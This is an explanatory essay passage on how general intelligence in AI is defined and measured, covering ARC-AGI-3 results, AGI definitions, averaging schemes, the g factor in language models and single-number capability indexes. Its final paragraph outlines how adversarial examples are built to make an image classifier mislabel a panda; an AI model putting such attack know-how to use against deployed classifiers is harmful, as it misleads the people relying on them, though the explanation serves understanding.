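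These results predate November's models, including Astra's successor. Work on harnesses has continued, and *VISTA* (October 2026) tests a visual harness with Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. But it uses the 25 public games, which are easier than the hidden ones and which *ARC-AGI-3* rules out as a measure of progress towards AGI.

### What the number of actions measures

*ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's report on the previous year's contest, treats action efficiency and learning efficiency as the same thing. They are closely related but can differ, because a player uses some actions to find out how a game works and others to carry out a plan, and the score adds them together. A player who was slow to understand a maze but then took the shortest route could score higher than one who understood it at once and wandered. The foundation could separate the two parts, because it has an estimate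 of the fewest actions each public game needs once the rules are known, but it does not do so in the headline score.

It is also uncertain whether the very low scores in March reflected slow learning. *DiG-bench* (2026) describes five text games that imitate the logic of five public ARC-AGI-3 games, with short strings of characters in place of coloured grids. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored below 1% on the official test, needed 29 steps per level on average in these games, against 47 for people. This suggests that much of its trouble was with seeing and spatial reasoning. The foundation disagrees, since the Duke harness got Opus 4.6 through a game using the same pictures. But that harness let the model examine the grid with code, which may have bypassed the problem. Five games are too few to settle the matter, and *DiG-bench* calls the result a crude view.

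The score also leaves out priors, the other half of Chollet's denominator. It counts only what a player does in the game, so comparing scores assumes that the players started with similar priors. This is roughly true for two members of the public but may be badly wrong for a person and a model.

### Evolution or schooling?

Alibaba trained Qwen3, a family of language models released in 2025, on about 36 trillion tokens. A common estimate is that a child has heard at most 100 million words by the age of 13, hundreds of thousands of times less. The comparison leaves out everything a child sees and touches, and most of the model's training text covers subjects the child knows nothing about, but no plausible correction for these differences closes the gap. So a leading model can be more efficient than people at learning a new game, yet far less efficient when all its training is counted. Which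 comparison matters depends on what kind of process training is.

One view treats a model's training as the counterpart of evolution. Hundreds of millions of years of selection shaped a newborn's brain to be ready to pick out objects, faces and speech, and people don't count those years against a child's intelligence. If training is the model's evolution, a fair comparison counts only the experience gained from the start of the game.

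Humans inherit far less information from evolution than a large model gets from training. The human genome has about three billion letters at two bits each, which is less than a gigabyte, and none of it describes French grammar or the rules of chess. A model with a trillion weights takes up a thousand gigabytes at one byte per weight, and its training text includes worked answers to many of the problems a tester might set. Training seems both to build a general ability to pick up patterns, as evolution did for us, and to supply specific knowledge, as schooling does.

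Chollet's formula adds priors and experience together in the denominator, so whether knowledge is labelled as one or the other matters less than one might expect. A fact that helps with the task raises the denominator, and so lowers the score for a given level of skill, whether the learner knew it beforehand or met it during practice. A fact that doesn't help has no effect. How much training counts therefore depends on how close it was to the test. For a model tested on a game about coloured blocks, having read all of Roman history adds nothing to the denominator, but having practised on a million similar games adds a great deal.

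There is some evidence for Opus 5 on how much of a gain on ARC-AGI-3 is new learning. Anthropic developed the model after the benchmark's format had become public, as The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes. Guanghan Ning tested it on Witness, his private set of interactive puzzle games, where it improved on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, by far less than it had on ARC-AGI-3. In a puzzle built from common mechanics, it stated the hidden rules before making a move, so it had not learned them from the game. When another puzzle combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on games of the same genre, though his test can't show what data Anthropic used. ARC Prize attributes the gain on ARC-AGI-3 to better reasoning, and both explanations could be true. No Witness results have been reported for Astra, so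 it is an open question how much of its 99.9% is new learning.

### Learning that stays in the context

A model's weights do not change during a game, but on Chollet's definition it can still be learning. It learns if it gains a skill that it lacked from evidence it has just received, wherever it stores the result. Fixed weights therefore don't show, as some people conclude, that the model is only applying what it learned in training. Astra's notes on one game recorded the lengths of several coloured mechanisms and which cells extended, shortened or turned them. These facts held only in that game, and the model used them to plan moves that it could not have planned at the start.

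The better objection is that the model may be recognising a kind of game it already knows and filling in the details. But people who have played ten card games also pick up an eleventh quickly this way, and we call that learning. The difference is one of degree, and it shows when the rules combine in ways that earlier practice doesn't cover, as in the Witness puzzle that Opus 5 handled badly. Adapting within a context is learning in Chollet's sense, but it counts for more the further the task is from the training.

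### Starting again every morning

Someone who has played fifty of these games will be better at the fifty-first, but a model that starts each game with an empty context will approach it exactly as it approached the first. Ben's score shows how this lowers efficiency in Chollet's terms. When a learner has to take in information again because it lost it, that counts as new experience, so a system that learns quickly and forgets everything can look efficient in one session and inefficient over a year.

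Researchers call the missing ability *continual learning*, which means taking in new knowledge and skills over time without losing the old ones. Simply training a network further on new material tends to damage what it knew before, a problem known as *catastrophic forgetting*. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Zweiger, Pari and colleagues had a small model read a passage, write its own study notes and update its weights by training on them. It then answered 47% of questions about the passage correctly without access to the text, up from about a third. But when it studied one passage after another, it did worse on the earlier ones. Notes in a file, like the hotel agent's, avoid this damage because they don't change the weights, but they are a poor way to pass on a feel for which faults are likely.

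A system without lasting memory can still have some intelligence. Henry Molaison lost the ability to form new lasting memories of facts and events after brain surgery in 1953, but he scored above average on an intelligence test two years later. He could follow an argument and solve a problem as long as he kept it in mind. He also got better at tracing a star in a mirror over several days, though he didn't remember having done it before. Working something out and retaining it are evidently separate abilities, since he lost much of the second and kept the first.

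An opposite case is a bigger problem for the definition. A surgeon might take twice as long as her colleagues to learn every operation but, at sixty, handle emergencies that they cannot. She gets some credit on Chollet's measure, because her colleagues score zero on any standard they never reach. But she ranks below them on every operation they all mastered, and the measure captures little of the judgement she now has. Psychologists draw a similar distinction between fluid and crystallised intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, doubts that the whole intuitive notion of intelligence reduces to skill-acquisition efficiency, though it accepts that such efficiency is a manifestation of intelligence. That seems right, because anyone hiring a surgeon would want to know what she can do now, and how quickly she learned it would matter mainly if the job were about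 to change.

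## General intelligence as matching the range of human abilities

Many people judge machines by whether their abilities match those of humans, regardless of how the machines acquired them. Matching human abilities is now the usual meaning of artificial general intelligence (AGI), but the term originally had other meanings, and people who use it still disagree about what a system has to match.

### From Gubrud to OpenAI

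The physicist Mark Gubrud used the term "artificial general intelligence" in 1997, in a paper on nanotechnology and international security. As Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) recount in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, he meant systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, that can acquire and reason with general knowledge, and that can be used in essentially any operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. The first requirement concerns the machinery, so a system much simpler and slower than the brain would fail it even if it could do everything a person does.

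Few people noticed Gubrud's paper. In 2001 Shane Legg, later co-author of the universal-intelligence formula, suggested the same phrase, "artificial general intelligence", as the title of a book that the AI researcher Ben Goertzel was preparing. According to Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), their group learned of Gubrud only around 2005, when he said in an online discussion that the term was his. The book appeared in 2007. Its definition requires "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control", the ability to solve varied complex problems in varied contexts, and the ability to learn to solve problems that the system did not know about when it was built. The definition does not mention people, so a versatile machine well below human level could meet it. A machine that outperformed everyone at everything could still fail to meet it if it lacked self-understanding.

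OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This standard is higher than Gubrud's in that the system has to do better than people, but it counts only work that somebody would pay for. Much of that work is physical, so a highly intelligent system that couldn't do physical work might not qualify.

OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly went further and treated AGI as an AI that could generate $100 billion in profit. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) object in *A Definition of AGI* that narrow technologies such as the iPhone have also earned enormous sums. Huxiu reports that when a reporter asked Greg Brockman in September whether he was formally declaring AGI, he replied that the term no longer had any bearing on the agreement with Microsoft and had become more of a spiritual concept.

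### Performance and generality

Researchers at Google DeepMind, led by Meredith Ringel Morris and including Legg, tried to clarify these definitions in *Levels of AGI* (2023) by separating two properties that people tend to confuse. *Performance* is how well a system does a task compared with people, and *generality* is how wide a range of tasks it can do at that standard. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, as Musser puts it in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, whereas the first large language models were general but barely articulate.

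| Level | Standard | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| Competent | At least the median skilled adult | Voice assistants | None |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammar checkers | None |
| Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue | None |
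| Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None |

To be rated general, a system has to reach the standard on most of a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. "Competent AGI" comes closest to what most people previously meant by "AGI".

The scheme allows a system to be called general without being called good, which earlier definitions did not. But Morris and her colleagues left the list of tasks to later work, and "most" has no meaning without one. Suppose a system reaches the median on 60 tasks out of 100. If a tester adds 40 tasks that require remembering events from the previous week, and the system can do none of them, it now meets the standard on 60 out of 140, which is less than half, and loses its rating even though the system itself has not changed.

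### A well-educated adult in ten parts

Hendrycks and colleagues define an AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in both the range and the standard of its cognitive abilities. They base their list of those abilities on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed over about a century by giving people many tests and looking for groups of tests on which scores rise and fall together. Each group is evidence of a *broad ability*, such as visual processing, which divides into narrower ones. The theory places a single general factor above all these abilities.

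*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) sets out one standard list of 16 broad abilities, including smell, touch and movement. Hendrycks and colleagues drop the bodily abilities because they want to measure a mind rather than its sensors or muscles. They rearrange the rest into ten domains worth ten points each, and count a score of 100 as AGI.

| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) | Where GPT-5 lost points |
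|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | Culture |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | Working out hidden rules |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | Sounds, images and films |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | Everything |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | Invented facts |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | Spatial reasoning, some perception |
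| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | Rhythm, music, the sounds within words |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | Everything but reading, writing and arithmetic |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** | |

The tasks are mostly easy for people. To test memory storage, an assessor might ask the model to summarise the end of a story that it read the day before. GPT-5 got no points on one reasoning task, the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which the player sorts cards by colour, shape or number and is told only "right" or "wrong". The rule changes without warning, and the player has to notice the change and find the new rule.

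The result is a *jagged* profile, very strong in some abilities and weak in others that people find no harder. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that developers hide the weaknesses with "capability contortions", such as using a huge context to make up for missing long-term memory or a search engine to make up for unreliable recall. These are inefficient and, in their view, break down on work that takes days or weeks. The hotel agent's saved note is a mild example. A tester would give some credit for memory when judging the whole agent, but none when judging only the model.

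The total is less exact than it looks, because anyone can do the grading and different graders may reach different totals. Also, no sample of well-educated adults took the tests to show what such people score. Hendrycks and colleagues say that 100% represents mastery of everything tested, not just a college degree, so many graduates would presumably score lower.

Tests of a domain can also measure different abilities under the same label. *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (2026) reports how several models did on adapted parts of the WAIS-IV, a standard adult intelligence test. They scored below the 1st percentile on perceptual reasoning but at or above the 98th on working memory, where GPT-5 has only four points out of ten in the table. The two working memory results are compatible because the WAIS-IV tests working memory mainly with numbers, while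 GPT-5 got full marks for text and lost its points on sounds and images.

These scores are now old. In August 2026 the project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and in November *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* still used the original table. No total score for a 2026 model seems to have appeared. Claude Opus 5's high score on the second set of ARC grid puzzles makes it likely that a current model would do better on reasoning, but the puzzles don't measure memory storage.

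### What one zero does to the total

The 57% is an unweighted average of the ten domain scores, so ten extra points in mathematics make up for ten missing points in memory. That is reasonable if abilities can replace one another, but not if they depend on one another like the parts of an engine, a comparison Hendrycks and colleagues make themselves. They warn that a system with a total of 90% and no memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the score for each domain along with the total.

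A *geometric mean* treats the domains as dependent. It is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, so a single zero makes the result zero. GPT-5 then scores 0%, the same as a system that can do nothing.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, looks for something between these extremes. He uses a family of averages:

M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) ÷ n)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to sₙ are the domain scores and p sets how far a strength can make up for a weakness. At p = 1 the formula gives the plain average. As p approaches 0 it approaches the geometric mean, and at p = −1 it gives the harmonic mean, which is harsher still. His final score is the average of M(p) over all values of p from −1 to 1. The table shows the effect on a system with just two domains, scoring 90% and 10%, and then Fourati's results for the real models. (He starts from 58% for GPT-5, one point above the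 published total.)

| p | Two domains, 90% and 10% | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 27% | 58% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 16% | 50% |
| 0 | 30% | 0% | 16% |
| −0.5 | 22.5% | 0% | 0% |
| −1 | 18% | 0% | 0% |
| Average over all p | 31.5% | 7% | 24% |

GPT-5's geometric mean is 16% instead of 0% because Fourati replaces every zero with one millionth, so that a single zero doesn't make the whole mean zero. The 16% depends heavily on that choice, since a replacement a thousand times smaller would halve it. The final score is much less sensitive and would drop only to about 22% if the zero were kept.

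Every strict average also depends on how the domains are divided. The list of 16 broad abilities treats long-term storage and retrieval as one ability. If we merge the two here, GPT-5 scores 20% in the merged domain and no longer has a zero in any domain. Its plain average rises from 57% to 61%, but its geometric mean rises from 0% to 54%. Splitting domains has the opposite effect. The score for on-the-spot reasoning is an average of five parts, and Fourati shows that GPT-5's 70% there falls to 19% with a weighted geometric mean, because the card-sorting part is zero.

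Fourati's measure gives GPT-5 a score of 24%, while the plain average gives it 58%. He supports his measure by noting that 24% is closer to what versions of GPT-5 scored on the second ARC test, about 10% to 18%. This is weak evidence, because the percentages measure different things and need not agree. His better argument is that an average can rise steadily while a model still has a serious weakness. If GPT-5's memory storage score went from 0% to 30%, the plain average would rise by only three points, although the model would be far more useful.

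### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

Burnell and colleagues, with Legg and Morris again among them, complain that earlier tests do not cover the full breadth of human cognition and lack solid comparisons with people. Their own framework of March 2026 has eight basic faculties:

- perception
- generation, which means producing text, speech or actions
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, or knowing and monitoring one's own thinking
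- executive functions, such as planning and resisting impulses

Two more faculties, problem solving and social cognition, draw on several of these. Speed accounts for a tenth of the score in Hendrycks's scheme, but it is not a faculty here because it depends partly on hardware. Testers should still record it. The framework covers what a system accomplishes, not how, so it doesn't specify whether a memory is stored in the weights or in a file.

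Testers first give the system many tasks for each faculty. The tasks should isolate that faculty, vary in difficulty and format, and stay private so that no developer can train on them. An independent body should check both the tasks and the results. Testers then give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a large sample of adults, which should be representative of the population except that everyone in it has finished secondary school. Finally, they work out what percentage of the sample the system outperforms in each faculty. If a thousand people take the memory tasks and the system does better than 730 of them, it is at the 73rd percentile for memory.

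Percentiles put the faculties on a common scale. Hendrycks's points do not, since a model with four points for vision and four for working memory may be further from an ordinary adult in one than in the other. But testers still have to combine many tasks into one score per faculty, so they must choose how to average those tasks. A model may also give different answers each time it does a task, so Burnell and colleagues want every percentile reported with its uncertainty.

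They regard a score below the human median in any of the ten faculties as a significant cognitive weakness. By that standard, most people have one. If the ten scores were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median in all of them. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, but even if every pair of scores had a correlation of 0.5, only about one person in eleven would be above the median in all ten. A system that achieved this would therefore be a better all-rounder than most of the people in the sample.

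So far the framework has no results for real systems. The three profiles in the paper are hypothetical, and good tests are scarce for several of the faculties. To fill the gaps, Google ran a contest on Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions, offering $200,000 for new tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition (Burnell and Kelly, 2026, *Measuring progress toward AGI*). Entries were due by 16 April, with results promised for 1 June. Some entrants have described their work. *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (Lothian, 2026), for example, describes a benchmark Lothian built for executive functions. But there seems to be no public list of winners, and the human sample would still have to take the winning tests before anyone could draw a profile.

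### Judging the definitions

NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced in September 2026 that AGI had arrived. AGI Society points out that neither he nor Brockman named a definition, a test or a threshold. Even naming a definition does not end the argument, because people can choose one that gives the answer they want.

Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, proposes a way to judge the definitions. He scores each one on five criteria for whether it can settle public claims, then audits who wrote it, who gains from it, who certifies that a system meets it, whether outsiders can check, and who may revise it. He argues that a phrase such as "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" leaves at least three choices unstated: which humans, which tasks, and under what conditions.

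Aguilera Briones tries the procedure on the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held only under definitions based purely on task performance. It did not hold under *Levels of AGI*, Hendrycks's profile or Chollet's learning efficiency, and it could not be settled under the economic definition without evidence that AI was replacing workers. His sources date from 2024 and 2025, before GPT-6 Astra's scores on the ARC games, so the result for learning efficiency may need revisiting. He also chose the definitions and did all the scoring himself, and he says the method still needs independent trials. The audit is the more useful half because readers can answer its questions without relying on his scores.

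*AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, from the consultancy Forrester, defines AGI as software that pursues goals across domains by learning skills, collaborating and building tools. But the first of its stages of AGI requires effective action only "within a specific domain under close supervision". Astra meets that standard, so Forrester concludes that AGI is here, even though a system that works in one domain lacks the generality in Forrester's own definition. Forrester, which both wrote and applied the definition, also sells companies advice on how to respond to AGI.

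### Nine faculties out of ten

A system that outperformed everyone in nine of Hendrycks's ten domains and scored zero in the other would have an arithmetic mean of 90%, a geometric mean of 0%, and a score of about 38% on Fourati's measure. *Levels of AGI* might still rate it superhuman because it beats everyone in most domains. Burnell and colleagues would say it cannot match the generality of human intelligence.

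How much a missing domain limits a system depends on which domain it is. A system that cannot hear can still read transcripts, and loses mainly music and spoken conversation. Deaf people would get few or no points for auditory processing, but we should not conclude that their intelligence is less general. A system that cannot reason on the spot cannot handle a problem unlike those it has met before, and its abilities in the other nine domains, including vast knowledge and great speed, do little to help.

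Memory storage falls between these cases. A system without it could give an excellent opinion on a patient today but could not follow her treatment over months unless someone else kept the records. Henry Molaison similarly could still reason well after his operation but needed other people's care for the rest of his life. He seems to have had some general intelligence without being able to do everything that adults generally can.

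A score of zero on one ability shows that a system does not match the range of human abilities, which is what these frameworks set out to measure. Whether it also shows a lack of general intelligence depends on how much the other abilities rely on the missing one, which an average score cannot show. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still have to find out how a weakness in each faculty affects real work.

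### Is the human range arbitrary?

"The human level is an arbitrary point," Goertzel told Musser. He and the other early AGI researchers expected machines to pass it and saw no reason to think people were the peak of intelligence. Nothing special happens to a machine when it moves from the 49th percentile of adults to the 51st.

The choice of abilities is open to the same complaint. A profile of human faculties leaves out abilities that people lack, and Burnell and colleagues note that some AI systems already have a few of these, such as sensing distances with laser pulses and producing images directly. The profiles also measure only the human abilities that their designers thought relevant to machines. Hendrycks's excludes smell, touch and movement, while DeepMind's includes movement but doesn't cover smell or touch in detail.

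Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the study of general intelligence has to start with people because they are the only existing example of it. This justifies starting with people but not treating their abilities as the definition. A more practical defence of that definition is that people designed nearly all jobs, tools and institutions around human abilities, so a system that lacks one of these abilities is likely to have difficulty somewhere.

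James Watt rated his steam engines in horsepower because his customers used horses. A mine owner could use the unit to work out how many horses an engine would replace, even though a horse is no more natural a measure of power than an ox. Similarly, comparing an AI system with the range of human abilities can help people judge what it could take over from them. The comparison does much less to explain what intelligence is. Legg and Hutter's definition avoids that limitation, but only by relying on a choice of weights instead.

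## Whether general intelligence is a single quantity

Watt could describe an engine with one number because power is a single quantity, but it is less clear whether intelligence is. A total score loses little information if abilities rise and fall together across systems, but if they vary independently, two systems with the same total may have almost no strengths in common. Psychologists have studied this question in people for more than a century, and researchers have recently applied their methods to language models.

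### Spearman's g

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman compared schoolchildren's marks in several subjects with their results on simple tests of the senses. Children who did well in classics also tended to do well in French, mathematics and telling musical notes apart. Psychologists call this pattern of positive correlations the *positive manifold*. A correlation of 1 means that two scores rise together perfectly, and 0 means that they are unrelated. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) reports that the average correlation between mental tests in people is about 0.45 to 0.50, and that researchers have found similar patterns in dogs and orangutans.

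Spearman proposed that a single factor, which he called *g*, lay behind the pattern. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) distinguishes two current meanings of *g*. *Psychometric g* is a statistical summary, the weighted total of test scores that best captures the differences between people. *Psychological g* would be something in the mind or brain that causes a person to be better or worse at everything. Spearman thought of it as mental energy. Later candidates include the speed of neural processing and a network linking the front of the brain to the parietal lobes.

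g is well established as a summary of test scores. Different sets of tests give values of g that correlate above 0.95 with one another, and g helps predict people's education, job performance and health. But a high correlation between tests can't establish that the scores have a single cause. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed how the pattern could arise without one. Suppose a mind has 100 small, unrelated abilities, and each test draws on 50 of them picked at random. Two tests will share about 25 abilities, which gives them a correlation of about 25/50, or 0.5. That is close to the correlation found in people, yet a dozen such tests would probably have no ability in common.

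Abilities may also strengthen one another, as when reading builds vocabulary, which in turn makes reading easier. On either explanation, g summarises a person's abilities without causing them, much as a share index summarises share prices without causing them.

### What a percentage of variance means

Researchers usually express the strength of a general factor as a share of the *variance*, a measure of how much scores differ from one test-taker to another. Suppose there are K tests, each rescaled to have a variance of 1, and every pair has the same correlation r. The total variance is then K. The best single summary is the sum of the scores divided by √K, and its variance works out at 1 + (K − 1)r. This summary is the *first principal component*, and its share of the total is

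(1 + (K − 1)r) ÷ K.

For four tests with correlations of 0.9, the share is (1 + 3 × 0.9) ÷ 4 = 0.925, or about 92%.

| Correlation between tests | Share with 4 tests | Share with 12 tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 8% |
| 0.45 (typical of people) | 59% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 92% | 91% |

The first component accounts for a higher percentage of the variance in a small set of tests than in a large one when the correlations between tests are the same. Even with four unrelated tests it accounts for 25%, because the variance is split equally among four components.

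### The same analysis on language models

In March 2024, Ilić and Gignac downloaded the test scores of 3,862 language models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and removed near-duplicates until 591 were left. They analysed scores on 12 tests of reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialised knowledge. All the correlations between tests were positive, with an average of 0.73, and a general factor accounted for about 66% of the variance, compared with 40% to 50% in people. The formula gives 75% for 12 tests with correlations of 0.73. The published figure is lower partly because the analysis attributes some of the overlap between the knowledge and reading tests to a narrower factor.

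Ilić and Gignac suggest several reasons why the factor is stronger in models than in people. Models don't get tired or distracted, and they can take tests with thousands of questions, so chance affects their scores less. The tests were also more alike than those in a good human test battery. None measured spatial ability, short-term memory or speed, and nine of the 12 came from a single multiple-choice benchmark, MMLU. A model that handled multiple-choice questions badly would have scored poorly on all nine, regardless of its knowledge of the subjects.

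Models with more weights tended to score higher on the general factor (a correlation of 0.54), and the rise was steepest among models with fewer than ten billion weights. Size may therefore be one shared cause of the test scores, along with the amount and quality of training data, which Ilić and Gignac couldn't measure. They call the factor "artificial general ability" because they leave open whether it reflects intelligence or only achievement. A model may have seen material similar to the test questions in training.

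Krakauer asked whether the factor had changed over time. He collected scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025 on 14 benchmarks, but more than half of the cells in his table were empty, so his main analyses use far fewer. The results below come from 22 models with scores on all four of MMLU, GSM8K (school arithmetic problems), MATH (competition mathematics) and HumanEval (short programming tasks).

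| Period | Models | Average correlation | Share of first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

The formula reproduces the first three percentages. It gives 57% for the last period, but the actual figure is higher because the correlations were unequal. Krakauer connects the fall to the arrival of reasoning models and to companies' growing use of different designs, tools and specialised training. He thinks AI is becoming more like a society of different minds than a single general intelligence.

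But the final figure rests on only four models. With four test-takers, three components always account for all the variance, so the first would explain at least a third of it even if the scores were pure noise. Krakauer says he cannot confirm a second factor statistically. Also, 64% is slightly more than the 59% that four tests would give if their scores correlated as they typically do in people. If the fall is real, it has brought the models closer to the pattern in people, who are the original example of general intelligence.

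The evidence for a fall is somewhat better in a set of five benchmarks that adds GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions. The first component's share dropped from 92% in the second period to 77% in the third, with seven models in each period. But some of this drop may have come from tests becoming too easy. As models approach full marks on a benchmark, the differences between their scores shrink and chance accounts for more of what remains, which lowers the correlations between benchmarks.

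The earlier, higher figures have a different problem, which is that later models are better at nearly everything, and this alone would make scores correlate across benchmarks. Similarly, shoe size correlates with vocabulary among children aged five to fifteen because both increase with age. When Krakauer removed the average trend over time from the scores of 19 models, the first component's share on five benchmarks fell from 90% to 77%. All the correlations stayed positive, so the trend explains only part of the general factor. Shared training data might explain more of it, since most companies train on overlapping web text. They also tune their models for the same benchmarks. Both practices would tend to make a model's strengths rise together even without a common mechanism.

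Krakauer also examined the correlations that remained after removing the first component. Seven of the ten were negative, which he takes to mean that models gain one ability at the expense of another. But subtracting each model's overall level produces negative correlations automatically, because results above that level have to balance results below it. With five benchmarks of roughly equal weight, the average correlation has to be about −0.25, and Krakauer's is −0.24. The way the benchmarks grouped is more informative. Competition mathematics grouped with graduate science, and school arithmetic with programming, which suggests two kinds of skill beneath the general factor.

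### One number per model

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, gives each model a single number. Few models have taken the same benchmarks, so the index has to combine results from different ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method behind it, which estimates the ability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark together. In the simplest version of this approach, a model's expected score depends only on the difference between the two:

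score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

Suppose an old model scores 50% on an easy benchmark and 12% on a medium one. If we set the easy benchmark's difficulty at 0, the old model's ability is 0 and the medium benchmark's difficulty is 2. A new model that scores 73% on the medium benchmark has an ability of 3. If it scores 27% on a hard benchmark, that benchmark's difficulty is 4. We can now estimate that the old model, which was never tested on the hard benchmark, would score about 2% on it.

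Epoch's scale has no natural zero or unit. Epoch sets it by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, according to *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers portray AI capabilities. The scores therefore do not mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) regards the lack of a natural unit as a drawback of combining many benchmarks, because the result no longer corresponds to something familiar such as hours of work.

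A single number is still useful for some purposes. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) needs one to work out whether AI services are getting cheaper after adjusting for quality, and estimates its own from many benchmarks. *Frontier Lag* repeated two of its main tests using other overall scales instead of Epoch's, and neither result changed direction.

The index doesn't show that ability is one-dimensional, because the method assumes this and would give each model a number even if the abilities were unrelated. Agreement between indexes built from different tests is better evidence. *Messier* (2026), a collection of agent test results, ranked 74 models using a different mix of benchmarks, and its ranking had a rank correlation of 0.84 with Epoch's. Some of that agreement must come from newer models being better at most things, but it suggests that the order doesn't depend much on Epoch's choice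 of benchmarks.

### The argument against a single scale

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue that no such number can measure general intelligence itself. Their target is the common picture of AI climbing a ladder from narrow systems through human-level ones to superintelligence. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Intelligence is the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and it is more general the wider the range of goals and environments.
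2. There are a great many kinds of goal and environment, and a system can be very good with some and poor with others.
3. There is no non-arbitrary way to divide these into types and decide how much each should count.
4. Therefore no single scale of general intelligence is privileged over the others.

Someone could always build a model that gives a system an intelligence score of 3.56, but someone else could build an equally plausible model that gives a very different score. Penalising serious weaknesses doesn't help, because the size of the penalty is another arbitrary choice. Chilson and Schwitzgebel don't accept human abilities as a neutral standard either, since people can't sense electric fields in water or calculate a hundred digits of pi in their heads.

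The third premise is the crucial one, and the difficulty of choosing weights for the Legg-Hutter formula supports it. But the conclusion is only that no scale is uniquely correct, and many scales could still give nearly the same answer.

How closely two testers' totals agree depends on how strongly the tests correlate. Suppose each tester chooses four different tests, with none in common, and every pair among the eight has the same correlation r. The totals then correlate at 4r ÷ (1 + 3r). If r is 0.9, the totals correlate at 0.97, so it hardly matters whose tests we use. If r is 0.45, they correlate at 0.77, and if r is 0.1, at only 0.31. The choice of tests is equally arbitrary in all three cases, but it does much more harm when r is 0.1. Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept something close to this when they say that a single scale loses a great deal of information *to the extent that* the correlations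 are weak.

Correlations also depend on which population is measured. In the invented scores below, people who know more also remember more, and so do models that know more.

| | Memory | Knowledge | Average | Average with knowledge counted three times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 70 | 30 | 50 | 40 |
| Person 2 | 80 | 40 | 60 | 50 |
| Person 3 | 90 | 50 | 70 | 60 |
| Model A | 10 | 70 | 40 | 55 |
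| Model B | 20 | 80 | 50 | 65 |
| Model C | 30 | 90 | 60 | 75 |

Both averages put the people in the same order and the models in the same order. But Person 3 comes top overall on the plain average, and Model C comes top when knowledge counts for more. So a single number works well for comparing people with each other or models with each other, but not for comparing people with models. The studies by Krakauer and by Ilić and Gignac included only language models, so we couldn't use even a very strong factor in their data to judge whether a model is more intelligent than a person.

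The same point applies to IQ tests. A person's score is informative because, among people, it correlates with many other abilities. Language models can score above the human average, but we can't assume they also have those other abilities. So the objection to Chilson and Schwitzgebel succeeds for comparisons between similar systems, but their argument still mostly holds for comparisons between models and people.

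### Familiar and strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel propose describing an intelligence by how much it resembles ours. *Familiar intelligence* works as typical human intelligence does, and *strange intelligence* combines abilities and failures in ways that surprise us. Familiarity is a matter of degree. A dog's intelligence, for example, is more familiar to us than an octopus's. A system can also be familiar in its behaviour but strange in the processes that produce it.

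Their main example is the *adversarial example*, an input altered slightly to make a trained network give a wrong answer. An image classifier assigns a probability to each of its labels, such as "panda" or "gibbon". An attacker calculates how changing each pixel would affect the probability of a wrong label, then shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that raises that probability. Nobody can see the individual changes, but together they can make the classifier label an obvious panda as a gibbon with high confidence.

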